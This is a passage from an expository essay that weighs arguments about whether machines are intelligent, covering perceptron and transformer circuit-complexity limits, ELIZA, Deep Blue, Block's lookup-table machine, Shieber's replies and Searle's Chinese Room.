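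Olazaran, a sociologist of science, found nothing "necessarily compelling" in Minsky and Papert's criticism. That seems right about their judgement of multilayer networks but wrong about their theorems, which anyone can check. In *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, Bottou (2017) thinks the right question is what Minsky and Papert had understood that perceptron researchers were missing, not whether the book killed perceptron research.

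In the 1980s a method called backpropagation made it practical to train networks with several layers. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth function, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Unlike Rosenblatt's procedure, it has no general guarantee of finding a solution, but it often works very well. Its success refuted Minsky and Papert's judgement that the extension to several layers was sterile, but it disproved none of their theorems. They reissued the book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue because, Liu writes, they felt that people had failed to learn its lesson.

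### Transformers and threshold circuits

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, all positions simultaneously collect information from other positions and then process it. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer text adds work within each layer but does not add layers.

This makes a transformer similar to a circuit of logic gates with a fixed *depth*, which is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through between input and output. Theorists sort tasks into classes by the resources they need as the input gets longer:

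- AC<sup>0</sup> contains the tasks that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do, where the number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input length.
- TC<sup>0</sup> also allows gates that fire when enough of their inputs are on. Such a gate is an artificial neuron with equal weights.
- NC<sup>1</sup> contains the tasks that circuits of two-input gates can do if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.
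- L contains the tasks that a computer can do with a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Minsky and Papert's method for connectedness meets this condition.
- P contains the tasks that a computer can do in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

Each class includes the ones before it. Parity is in TC<sup>0</sup>, since the network of 400 hidden units that computes it for a grid of 400 squares is a circuit of this type.

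Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers with limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC<sup>0</sup>. The number of bits in each value may grow with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to identify any position in the text. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain the usual method for such proofs, which is to build a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then join the circuits for all the layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is also fixed.

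If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, no such transformer can follow every step-by-step process in a single pass. One such process is tracking a ball under one of five cups through any number of swaps. If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than L, no such transformer can always tell whether a path connects two points in a network, which is a more general version of the connectedness problem. If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P, none can exactly solve systems of linear equations of every size.

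Most theorists expect all of these classes to differ, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC<sup>0</sup> differs from P is still an open question. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) also leaves a question open about a specific task, which is whether TC<sup>0</sup> circuits can, in general, work out what a student knows from a deep tree of prerequisites. One limit needs no unproved assumption. If the number of binary digits of precision stays constant however long the text is, a transformer can compute only what is in AC<sup>0</sup>, and no AC<sup>0</sup> circuit can tell whether most of the digits in a long string of zeros and ones are ones.

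Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any network as parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. Parallel processing makes it practical to train very large models, so the feature that made these models successful may also limit them.

### Writing out the steps

A language model does not have to answer in a single pass. It can write intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, and read them back as part of its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length *n*:

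| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only tasks in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Only tasks in L |
| About *n* | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the tasks in P |

With the cups, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so each pass handles only one swap. In the general proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, producing one token for each step. To read the tape at the machine's current location, the transformer finds the last step at which the machine was there and retrieves the symbol written then. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which positions collect information) and a slight change to how the network rescales its values.

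Transformers can also get more steps without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses "looped" transformers, which send their internal values through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer with a fixed number of loops stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, even with blank tokens as extra working space. With these tokens and a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can compute everything that threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can, which includes all of L. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends the comparison to transformers whose values have a constant number of digits, which match circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates.

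Extra steps can remove the limit without adding parameters, because the loops reuse the same weights. Extra space alone does not remove it.

### What a proved limit shows about general intelligence

Each of these proofs names a structure, a task and the reason why that structure cannot do that task. Someone who only points out that a machine has fewer connections than a brain names a structure and leaves out the rest. Such a person could also draw the wrong practical conclusion, because a transformer with a thousand times as many parameters but the same fixed number of layers is still confined to TC<sup>0</sup>. (Some other proofs do concern size itself, such as lower bounds on the description length of general predictors.)

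The proofs explain a machine's failure by its structure, so they apply to anything with that structure but may not apply to a machine with a different one. A critic must still show that general intelligence requires the task the machine cannot do. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, made this point in a 1970 reply to Minsky and Papert that Olazaran quotes. People cannot see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, or which of the two patterns on the cover of *Perceptrons* is connected. If failing these tests ruled out general intelligence, people would not have it either.

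But people can count the dots or trace the pattern with a finger, and a simple perceptron cannot do anything similar. Its limits were one good reason, among others, to deny that it was generally intelligent. A transformer that must answer in one pass is similarly limited on long step-by-step problems. A transformer that can write out intermediate steps is more like a person with paper, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most modern language models do this. It would be unfair to compare a person who has paper and plenty of time with a model that has neither.

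The limits also concern exact answers to inputs of unlimited length. A person without paper also fails at long enough problems, because human memory is finite. The theorems do not show whether a system fails at lengths that come up in practice, which is what matters for general intelligence. There was some evidence of such failures in 2023, when Merrill and Sabharwal cited a finding that GPT-4, then a leading model, did worse on problems that needed longer chains of dependent steps.

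The positive results show that some setting of the weights would let a transformer use written steps to do any task in P, but not that training will find that setting. Widrow was unable to overcome the same difficulty. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the number of passes may be impractically large. One has to test a particular model to find out how well it uses its written steps.

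## ELIZA and Deep Blue: programs whose workings were explained

People also deny that a program is intelligent by explaining how it works. If the method is simple or mechanical, they conclude that the behaviour didn't involve intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued this way about his own chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966, and many commentators did the same about IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, in 1997. Neither program was generally intelligent, but the explanation was a much better reason to conclude this about ELIZA than about Deep Blue.

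### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA held typed conversations in English, and with its best-known script, DOCTOR, it imitated a psychotherapist. As Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained, a script is a list of keywords with rules attached. A decomposition rule is a template that splits a sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule combines some of those parts with stock words to make a reply. If the user types "You are very helpful", the program goes through four steps:

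1. It scans the sentence for keywords and finds "you". During the scan it also replaces "you" with "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first decomposition rule for "you", which fits only sentences that contain "I remind you of". This one does not.
3. It tries the next rule, which fits any sentence that contains "I are". The rule splits the sentence into four parts: an empty part (nothing comes before "I"), "I", "are" and "very helpful".
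4. It applies the reassembly rule "What makes you think I am", followed by the fourth part, and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

ELIZA answers the next sentence that fits this template with a reply beginning "Does it please you to believe I am", and it uses all four replies before repeating one.

If a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank usually determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" can outrank "I", because people who say "everybody" often have someone in particular in mind. If there is no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or uses something it stored earlier. In Weizenbaum's published conversation, the user says early on that "my boyfriend made me come here". Much later the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend.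 The program had stored a reworded copy of the earlier sentence because it contained "my", and printed this apparent therapist's insight because "bullies" was not a keyword.

The largest script Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got the original program running again from a printout. With its supporting functions, the program came to about 2,600 lines of code, and it reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

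### When explaining a program counts against it

Weizenbaum began his paper with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". He wrote that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curiosity rather than as intelligent. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to see ELIZA this way because some users were very hard to convince that it was not human. Jeff Shrager argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) that he had meant to study this kind of confusion but ended up adding to it.

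Turing described the same reaction in 1948, in the closing section of *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that whether we consider something intelligent depends on our "state of mind and training" no less than on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. Turing suggested an experiment in which a rather poor chess player faces an unseen opponent, who is either another poor player or someone following written rules for choosing moves. The player may find it hard to tell which, and Turing said he had tried a version of the experiment himself.

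An explanation of how a program works is evidence against its intelligence only if it reveals something the program cannot do. If knowing the rules were enough to disqualify a machine, a complete theory of the brain would show that people are not intelligent either. Turing did not say that a person who knows the rules is a better judge of intelligence than one who doesn't.

When the user in ELIZA's published conversation complains that men are "always bugging us about something or other", ELIZA sensibly asks for a specific example. But the rule for "always" ignores the rest of the sentence, so anyone who reads the script can work out that "A triangle always has three sides" may get the same request. The rule for "your" is written for sentences in which only the name of a thing follows that word. When Lane and colleagues typed "your foot itches", the program replied "WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED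 OVER MY FOOT ITCHES".

A more basic failure was that ELIZA stored too little to draw valid conclusions from what it was told. Weizenbaum wrote that this ability, not the ability to keep a conversation going, is the crucial test of understanding. ELIZA discarded everything except a few sentences containing "my", so it could not detect the contradiction if a user said that he was not married and later mentioned his wife.

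This objection is a less formal version of Minsky and Papert's proofs about perceptrons, and it applies to large programs as well as small ones. Weizenbaum noted that the program itself, not any particular script, limited ELIZA's "understanding". With 50,000 keywords, ELIZA would have given fewer silly replies but still drawn no conclusions. The short script mainly made the failures easy to predict.

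These limits went unnoticed for as long as they did because Weizenbaum had given ELIZA the role of a psychiatrist. If you tell a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride and he says "Tell me about boats", you assume that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so supplied the knowledge and insight that the program lacked.

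Weizenbaum was probably too confident that explaining a program dispels its magic. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that knowing how a system works often fails to remove the impression of a mind, and points out that people respond socially to computers even while knowing they are machines. But this concerns people's impressions, and ELIZA could not draw conclusions regardless of the impression it made.

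### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version the year before.

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching. From the current position, it generated its own possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. At the end of each line of play, an evaluation function scored the position using features that chess players consider important, such as which pieces each side had left and how safe the kings were. The computer then worked backwards, assuming that each side would always choose its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

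Deep Blue had 30 processors, each with 16 chips that IBM had designed for chess. Every chip had its own move generator and evaluation function, and the designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books. Together the 480 chips examined about 200 million positions a second.

At this speed and three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions. A typical chess position allows about 35 legal moves, so a search of every line would reach only about seven moves ahead, counting the moves of both sides. Chess programs therefore skip lines that cannot affect the decision. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees a score of +1. It starts to examine a second move, and the first reply it considers brings the score down to −2. It can reject the second move immediately, because the opponent would choose a different reply only if it lowered the score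 further. If the program examines the best moves first, this trick roughly doubles the depth it can reach in the same time.

### The complaint about brute force

People called this method "brute force", and many took it as proof that Deep Blue was not intelligent. *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a mailing-list discussion of the match, quotes a text that describes the computer as less intelligent than "the stupidest person" and includes the line "It doesn't think, it reacts." Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, reported that many commentators saw no intelligence in a machine that searched millions of move sequences "blindly", without understanding the position.

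Critics objected to the kind of operations Deep Blue performed, not to their number, since it examined far more positions than any grandmaster is aware of considering. People had said almost the reverse about early computers. McCulloch's remark about the flatworm was that a calculator had too few relays.

McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, replied that the commentators wrongly assumed that intelligent behaviour can come only from intelligent steps. Any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller pieces of behaviour that are not intelligent, because otherwise it leaves the intelligence unexplained. The brain presumably works because billions of neurons carry out tiny operations, none of which is intelligent by itself.

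McDermott also doubted that people know how they play chess. When people said that grandmasters do not examine 200 million positions a second, McDermott asked how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters are not aware of doing so, but McDermott pointed out that we are unaware of almost everything that goes on in our minds. McDermott agreed that grandmasters probably do not search as Deep Blue does, but asked readers to suppose that much of their skill comes from comparing the board with 10,000 positions they have studied. We call this insight because the right position "just occurs to them". If a computer laboriously checked the same positions, we would see how it worked and call it blind.

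This is a good answer to anyone who rejects Deep Blue only because its individual steps are mechanical. It does not show that Deep Blue was intelligent, since ELIZA also consisted of mechanical steps. The programs have to be judged by what their steps achieve together. Deep Blue's steps produced world-class chess, whereas ELIZA's produced sentences that made sense only if the user interpreted them generously.

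McDermott compared people who deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess to someone who denies that airplanes fly, on the grounds that their wings do not flap. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had used the same comparison a year earlier to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times article about the 1996 match that ran in the Spokesman-Review, quotes him as saying that one can bypass deep thinking in chess "the way you can fly without flapping your wings". McDermott likened thinking to flying, which is a result, while Hofstadter likened it to flapping, which is a method. The comparison cannot settle which of them is right, and they could disagree about whether Deep Blue thought even if they agreed on every fact about it.

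The same article shows that experts disagreed about how much Deep Blue relied on brute force. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, said he had not understood that the advance would come from brute force rather than selectivity, which is knowing where to look. But he thought Deep Blue also had some selectivity, because it could recognise and discard useless possibilities, and he was willing to call what it did thinking. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, saying that chess is mathematically trivial because both players have perfect information, and that human intelligence requires consciousness. Searle's point about consciousness, like Jefferson's in 1949, does not depend on how complex the machine is.

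McDermott agreed with the commentators that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent, but his reason was different. He thought it was not intelligent "because it is so narrow". It could win a game of chess, but it could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He thought it was at most a "little bit" intelligent.

Deep Blue's narrowness is the better objection to calling it generally intelligent. The objection follows from the definition, which requires a wide range of tasks, and it applies equally to people, since somebody who could only choose chess moves would not be generally intelligent either. A machine could also overcome it by doing more things. Knowing how Deep Blue worked did help to show that it was narrow. Anyone who knew that its chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions could tell that it would be useless at nearly everything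 else, even though nobody could predict its moves from a description of its method, the way one can predict ELIZA's replies.

### The AI effect

Deep Blue is a standard example of the "AI effect", the habit of no longer calling a task "intelligent" once a machine can do it. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who observed that every time a computer did something new, such as play good checkers, many critics said "but that's not thinking". *Quote*, a post to a linguistics mailing list, collects early versions of the idea. In 1979 Hofstadter attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler the saying that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". An anonymous version from 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI", is closer to what Turing and Weizenbaum had noticed.

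Krašovec argues that people are unfairly moving the standard for intelligence. Krašovec's example is AlphaGo, a program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game go in 2016. Before the match, people said that go required something like artistic intuition, which machines could not have. Afterwards, one critic grouped go with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles", and another explained AlphaGo's surprising moves as "statistical analysis at scale". Krašovec replies that one could equally dismiss Lee Sedol's play as neurochemical activity. Krašovec thinks people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they feel that an intelligent machine would have to be self-aware. Since they are sure that machines are not self-aware, they deny that machines are intelligent.

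The reply about neurochemistry is sound, and it works against any objection of the form "it is only a process of this kind", including the later one that language models are "just predicting the next word". The accusation of moving the standard is harder to prove, because it requires the same person's opinion from before and after 2016. Krašovec mostly compares what some people said before that year with what other people said afterwards.

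Hofstadter is such a person, and his case supports a more charitable reading. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had treated chess as a creative activity comparable to music or literature. By 1996 the progress of chess programs had changed his mind, and he said so openly: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Machines that could play chess and do little else were good evidence against his earlier belief. Among people, skill at chess tends to go with other abilities, so it had been reasonable to expect the same of machines, but Deep Blue showed that the skill can exist without those abilities.

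This reading is clearly correct for chess and general intelligence. It would be less convincing if people used it every time without saying in advance what would change their minds. Hofstadter did name something at the time. He said that music and literature required a soul, and that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created them at an artistic level. Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, was more sceptical of the exercise and asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested go, or filling in a tax form without being audited.

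The charitable reading also works only for one task at a time. A machine that can only play chess shows that chess does not require general intelligence, and one that can only play go shows the same about go. But if a single machine could do most of what people can do, including tasks its designers had not prepared it for, we could not dismiss its abilities one by one, because general intelligence is the ability to do all those things.

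## The lookup-table machine: whether inner structure matters at all

A few odd sentences were enough to show that ELIZA was unintelligent, without anyone reading its script. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that uses an even simpler method but whose conversation never breaks down. The paper is the main philosophical argument for looking inside a machine before calling it intelligent.

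### Block's machine

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says. He asked readers to imagine a clever team of programmers with a very large grant, who build a machine as follows:

1. They list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite.
2. They keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might work out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
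3. They record these strings on tape. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on.

The lookup-table machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of first. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. According to *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection to Turing's test in 1956.

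Block's conclusion is much weaker than that of the argument from neural complexity. He claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible replies, looking them up, is not intelligent. It does not follow that a machine has to resemble a brain to be intelligent. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from ours, and he thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent.

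Block gave two explanations of why a machine that looks up its replies is not intelligent. One is that the machine only echoes other people's intelligence, like a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. But Block added in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. His main explanation was therefore that its information processing is too elementary and lacks a certain "richness", which he admitted he could not define. McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), also rules out a table that sentient beings create by acting out the replies. This seems a good rule, because otherwise we may be judging who deserves credit for a reply instead of whether the machine is intelligent.

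McDermott defended Deep Blue by pointing out that any intelligent system must consist of unintelligent steps. This defense is weaker for the lookup table, because its replies don't build on each other the way Deep Blue's steps do when the score of one position affects the choice between others. Each of the table's replies comes from one stored string, and the machine would still give that reply if somebody erased all the other strings.

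### How large the table would be

Suppose that a conversation is 1,500 characters long, counting both speakers, and uses only the 26 letters and the space. That is about 300 words, or a minute and a half of speech. There are 27<sup>1500</sup>, or about 10<sup>2147</sup>, possible strings of this length. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need the atoms of about 10<sup>2067</sup> universes. The possible strings outnumber the atoms in our universe once the length reaches 56 characters.

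This count is too high for Block's machine, because nearly all of the strings are gibberish. There are several ways to reduce it:

| What the table stores | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|
| Every string of 1,500 characters | 10<sup>2147</sup> |
| One reply to each thing the interrogator could type in 750 characters | 3 × 10<sup>1073</sup> |
| Only plausible English, 1,500 characters | 4 × 10<sup>451</sup> |
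| One reply to each plausible thing the interrogator could type in 750 characters | 6 × 10<sup>225</sup> |
| Block's estimate for an hour: 100 sentences, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful choices for each | 10<sup>1500</sup> |

The rows with one reply are for a variant of the machine that Block also described, in which the programmers store the conversation as a branching tree with a single reply at each point. The rows for plausible English use Shieber's figure of about one bit per character, which makes the next character on average about as hard to predict as a coin toss. These rows slightly understate the size needed, because an interrogator could expose the machine by typing nonsense.

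The smallest of these tables still has more than 10<sup>211</sup> times as many entries as a brain with 100 trillion synapses has synapses. If Block is right that the table is unintelligent, no number of parts is sufficient for intelligence. LeCun's comparison of language models with cats suggested the same about real systems, though someone could reply that those models needed a few more parts. That reply doesn't work for the table, since a table for two hours of conversation would be vastly larger than one for an hour and no more intelligent.

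The lookup table is large, so it does not show that complexity is unnecessary. But it is complex only in the number of its parts, which only store text and do not affect one another. A defender of the argument from neural complexity could therefore reasonably say that the brain's complexity lies in the interactions among its parts. The defender would then have to measure those interactions in the machine rather than count its parts.

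The table's description length may be small as well. Block allowed that the programmers might work out the replies from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha. A fairly short program could then regenerate the whole table by going through every possible conversation and recording what the theory predicts, so the table's shortest description would be hardly longer than the theory. But the machine stores each result separately, while a program that applied the theory as needed could give the same replies using a tiny fraction of the space. That program could also continue the conversation after the hour was up, when the table would have no more replies.

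*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives a more familiar example from arithmetic. A child who has memorized the multiplication tables is using a lookup table, which takes less computation but more memory. This works well for small numbers, but a table of the products of all pairs of numbers with up to 40 digits would need 10<sup>80</sup> entries, about as many as there are atoms in the universe. The rules for long multiplication fit on a page and work for numbers of any length.

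Whether Block's machine would be generally intelligent depends on the definition. Under Legg and Hutter's, which is based only on how well an agent achieves its goals, its conversation would score very highly as long as the stored replies lasted. It would not score highly under Chollet's, because the machine never learns. If general intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks, the machine is hard to classify, because its makers have prepared for everything that anyone could type within the hour. It meets no unfamiliar task until the hour is over, and then it fails completely.

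### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block knew that nobody could build the machine, but he argued that it only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample would refute it. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, so that the tapes could fit inside a head. Shieber, a computer scientist, answered that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

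Shieber granted that passing a conversation test does not logically prove intelligence. He argued, however, that in practice a short test can rule out memorisation with near certainty. His argument has two parts:

- **Sampling.** A machine that knew the questions in advance could store only those answers, so the judge has to choose them unpredictably. Suppose that a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. The probability that it handles more than three quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is then less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000.
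- **Storage.** To memorise half of all possible conversations, a machine needs storage that grows exponentially with their length. Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10<sup>200</sup> bits, which was a deliberate overestimate. Since 10<sup>200</sup> is about 2<sup>670</sup>, and English carries about one bit per character, a conversation of 670 characters is enough to defeat any table. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

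The result hardly depends on the estimate of the universe's capacity. If the true figure were 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the judge would need about 800 words, which would still fit within the five minutes Turing had in mind.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit further by considering how long it takes to consult such a large memory. A bigger memory can hold longer conversations, but signals cannot travel faster than light, so its outer parts may be too far away to supply a reply in time. If a signal has to reach the edge and return within the test, the best compromise is a memory with a radius of about four million kilometres, which could sustain a conversation for 27 seconds. With the surface-area limit on information, the figure falls to 18 seconds. A memory with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a trillion bits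 per cubic centimetre could sustain a conversation for less than six seconds.

Real judges do not choose conversations at random, and Shieber offered the sampling argument as an analogy, not a formal proof. Block proposed a hybrid that would store replies to the most likely questions in a fairly small table and fill the gaps with some of ELIZA's methods, and noted that many people in a long test would get bored, ramble or complain. Shieber's calculation does not rule out this hybrid. But one cannot simply stipulate that it would pass. Someone would have to build it to find out how well it copes with a searching interrogator. McDermott likewise requires the table to be exhaustive and not to depend on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks".

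Shieber's argument therefore does not refute Block's conclusion about the concept of intelligence, but it greatly reduces the need to look inside any actual machine. If a machine converses well for an hour with someone who asks unpredictable questions, we know that it is not Block's machine. A language model with a trillion parameters could not contain the smallest table above, even if each parameter stored a hundred bits. It may have memorised many answers, but it must produce most of its replies in some other way. Here a machine's small size is evidence in its favour, because it had less room to store answers.

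In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) used the table against the claim that no computer could ever pass Turing's test. He allowed a conversation of up to 10<sup>20</sup> bits. A table of all such conversations would be finite, so a computer with enough memory could use it to pass. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass must therefore claim that passing takes too much time, memory or program code. They could conjecture, for example, that no program could pass with far fewer resources than the table needs. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this, and thought there was little hope of proving it with current mathematics. Someone who says that a machine is too small to be intelligent has the same problem. There are theorems about what perceptrons and transformers need for particular tasks, but nobody has proved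 a useful minimum for open-ended conversation.

Aaronson was more cautious about what a compact program would show if it did pass. Some philosophers hold that we could explain its success only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. If they are right, the difference between a mind and a mindless lookup table could depend on whether a system's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson found this idea extremely interesting but was reluctant to take a position on it.

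That caution is reasonable, because compactness rules out the table but may not rule out every other unintelligent method. Block described a robot whose computer uses a theory of your psychology to work out what you would say, and then says it. He thought the robot was arguably unintelligent even though its size need not grow exponentially. This example is much less convincing than the table, because the robot could deal with any new task that you could. Block later told Shieber that his claim about the robot went too far.

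### Measuring how far a system goes beyond what it stores

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, describes more exactly what the table is missing. He defines the "intelligence density" of a system as log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length in bits of the program and data that specify the system. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other. How the ratio changes as the tasks get larger matters most. A system "memorizes" if *C* has to grow with the number of outputs, and "knows" a subject if *C* stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without limit.

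Choi estimates that a table of one-digit products takes 700 bits, and that the rules for long multiplication, with that table included, take 800. If a two-digit table needs 14 bits for each of its 10,000 products, the definition gives these results:

| Method | Length of the numbers | *C* in bits | log<sub>2</sub> *N* | Intelligence density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 digit | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
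| Lookup table | 2 digits | 140,000 | 13.3 | 0.0001 |
| Long multiplication | 2 digits | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication | 1,000 digits | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |

As the numbers get longer, the table's density falls while the rules' density rises without limit. Choi calculates a density of about 10<sup>−400</sup> for a version of Block's machine that stores a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Because *C* is in the denominator, this measure penalizes a system for its size, which is roughly the opposite of the argument from neural complexity.

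There is some evidence that Choi did not choose his formula just to get the verdict he wanted on the table. Teachers already distinguish a pupil who has memorized some products from one who can multiply, and the formula treats people and machines alike. It also has a consequence that nobody would have added just to exclude Block's machine. An electronic circuit that adds two numbers needs about twice as many logic gates to add numbers twice as long, so its density stays constant. Choi therefore says that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition, but that an addition program giving exactly the same answers does know it.

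The formula works less well on a table for conversations of limited length. Its *C* and *N* are fixed, but people are limited too, and Block pointed out that no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. Choi therefore treats working memory, such as scratch paper, as separate from the system, and asks what the system's fixed rules could do with unlimited memory. This is a sensible idealisation, but Block had already replied to a similar proposal by saying that we can't decide which parts of a system to extend without a theory of how it works inside. Choi's definition therefore depends on inner structure, as Block thought any adequate definition must.

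If *C* is strictly description length, then a table generated from a theory of Aunt Bertha has a small *C*. One could extend the table to longer conversations with almost no increase in *C*, so by Choi's definition it would know how to converse. Choi avoids this result by multiplying the number of entries by the bits in each, which counts the table as its makers stored it. This begs the question against anyone who thinks that only behaviour matters, because they consider the method of storage irrelevant, but it gives those who already agree with Block about the table a useful suggestion about what "richness" might be.

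Even then, the definition is about generalising within a subject, while general intelligence also requires breadth. A program that can only multiply satisfies the definition. So does a source of random text, as Choi acknowledges, unless one separately checks that the outputs are correct.

### The Chinese Room and the size of the program

John Searle made a better-known objection to judging machines by their conversation. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

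Many critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle found it absurd that adding "bits of paper" to a man could produce understanding. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett objected that this phrase made the program seem small. A program that could pass any such test would be far larger than any that existed then, so Dennett thought it fairer to imagine the man together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

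The room would also be far slower than the story suggests. If a computer took a billion steps to produce a reply, a man who did one step a second would need about 32 years. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argued that speed is part of intelligence, since a creature that works things out too late to act on them is not intelligent in practice. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made a related point in 1990 with a "luminous room". A man in a dark room waves a magnet, creating electromagnetic waves, but sees no light. He would be wrong to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic wave, because his waves oscillate far too slowly and are far too weak to see.

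The luminous room gives us good reason to distrust our impression that nothing in the Chinese Room understands, but little reason to believe that something does. Physicists have a well-tested theory of which waves are visible, but nobody has a comparable theory of which programs understand.

Searle answered that size is irrelevant. A program consists of rules for manipulating symbols, and he saw no way for a system to attach meaning to the symbols by following such rules, even if it were as large as the Library of Congress. He asked his critics to suppose that the man memorises the whole rulebook and does all the calculations in his head. The man then contains the whole system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Our intuitions about this version may be no more reliable, since we have to imagine a man with a superhuman memory. When Searle and Dennett argued again in The New York Review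 of Books after a 1995 review, Searle said that Dennett had mistaken his argument for one about consciousness, when it was about whether the man understands Chinese at all.

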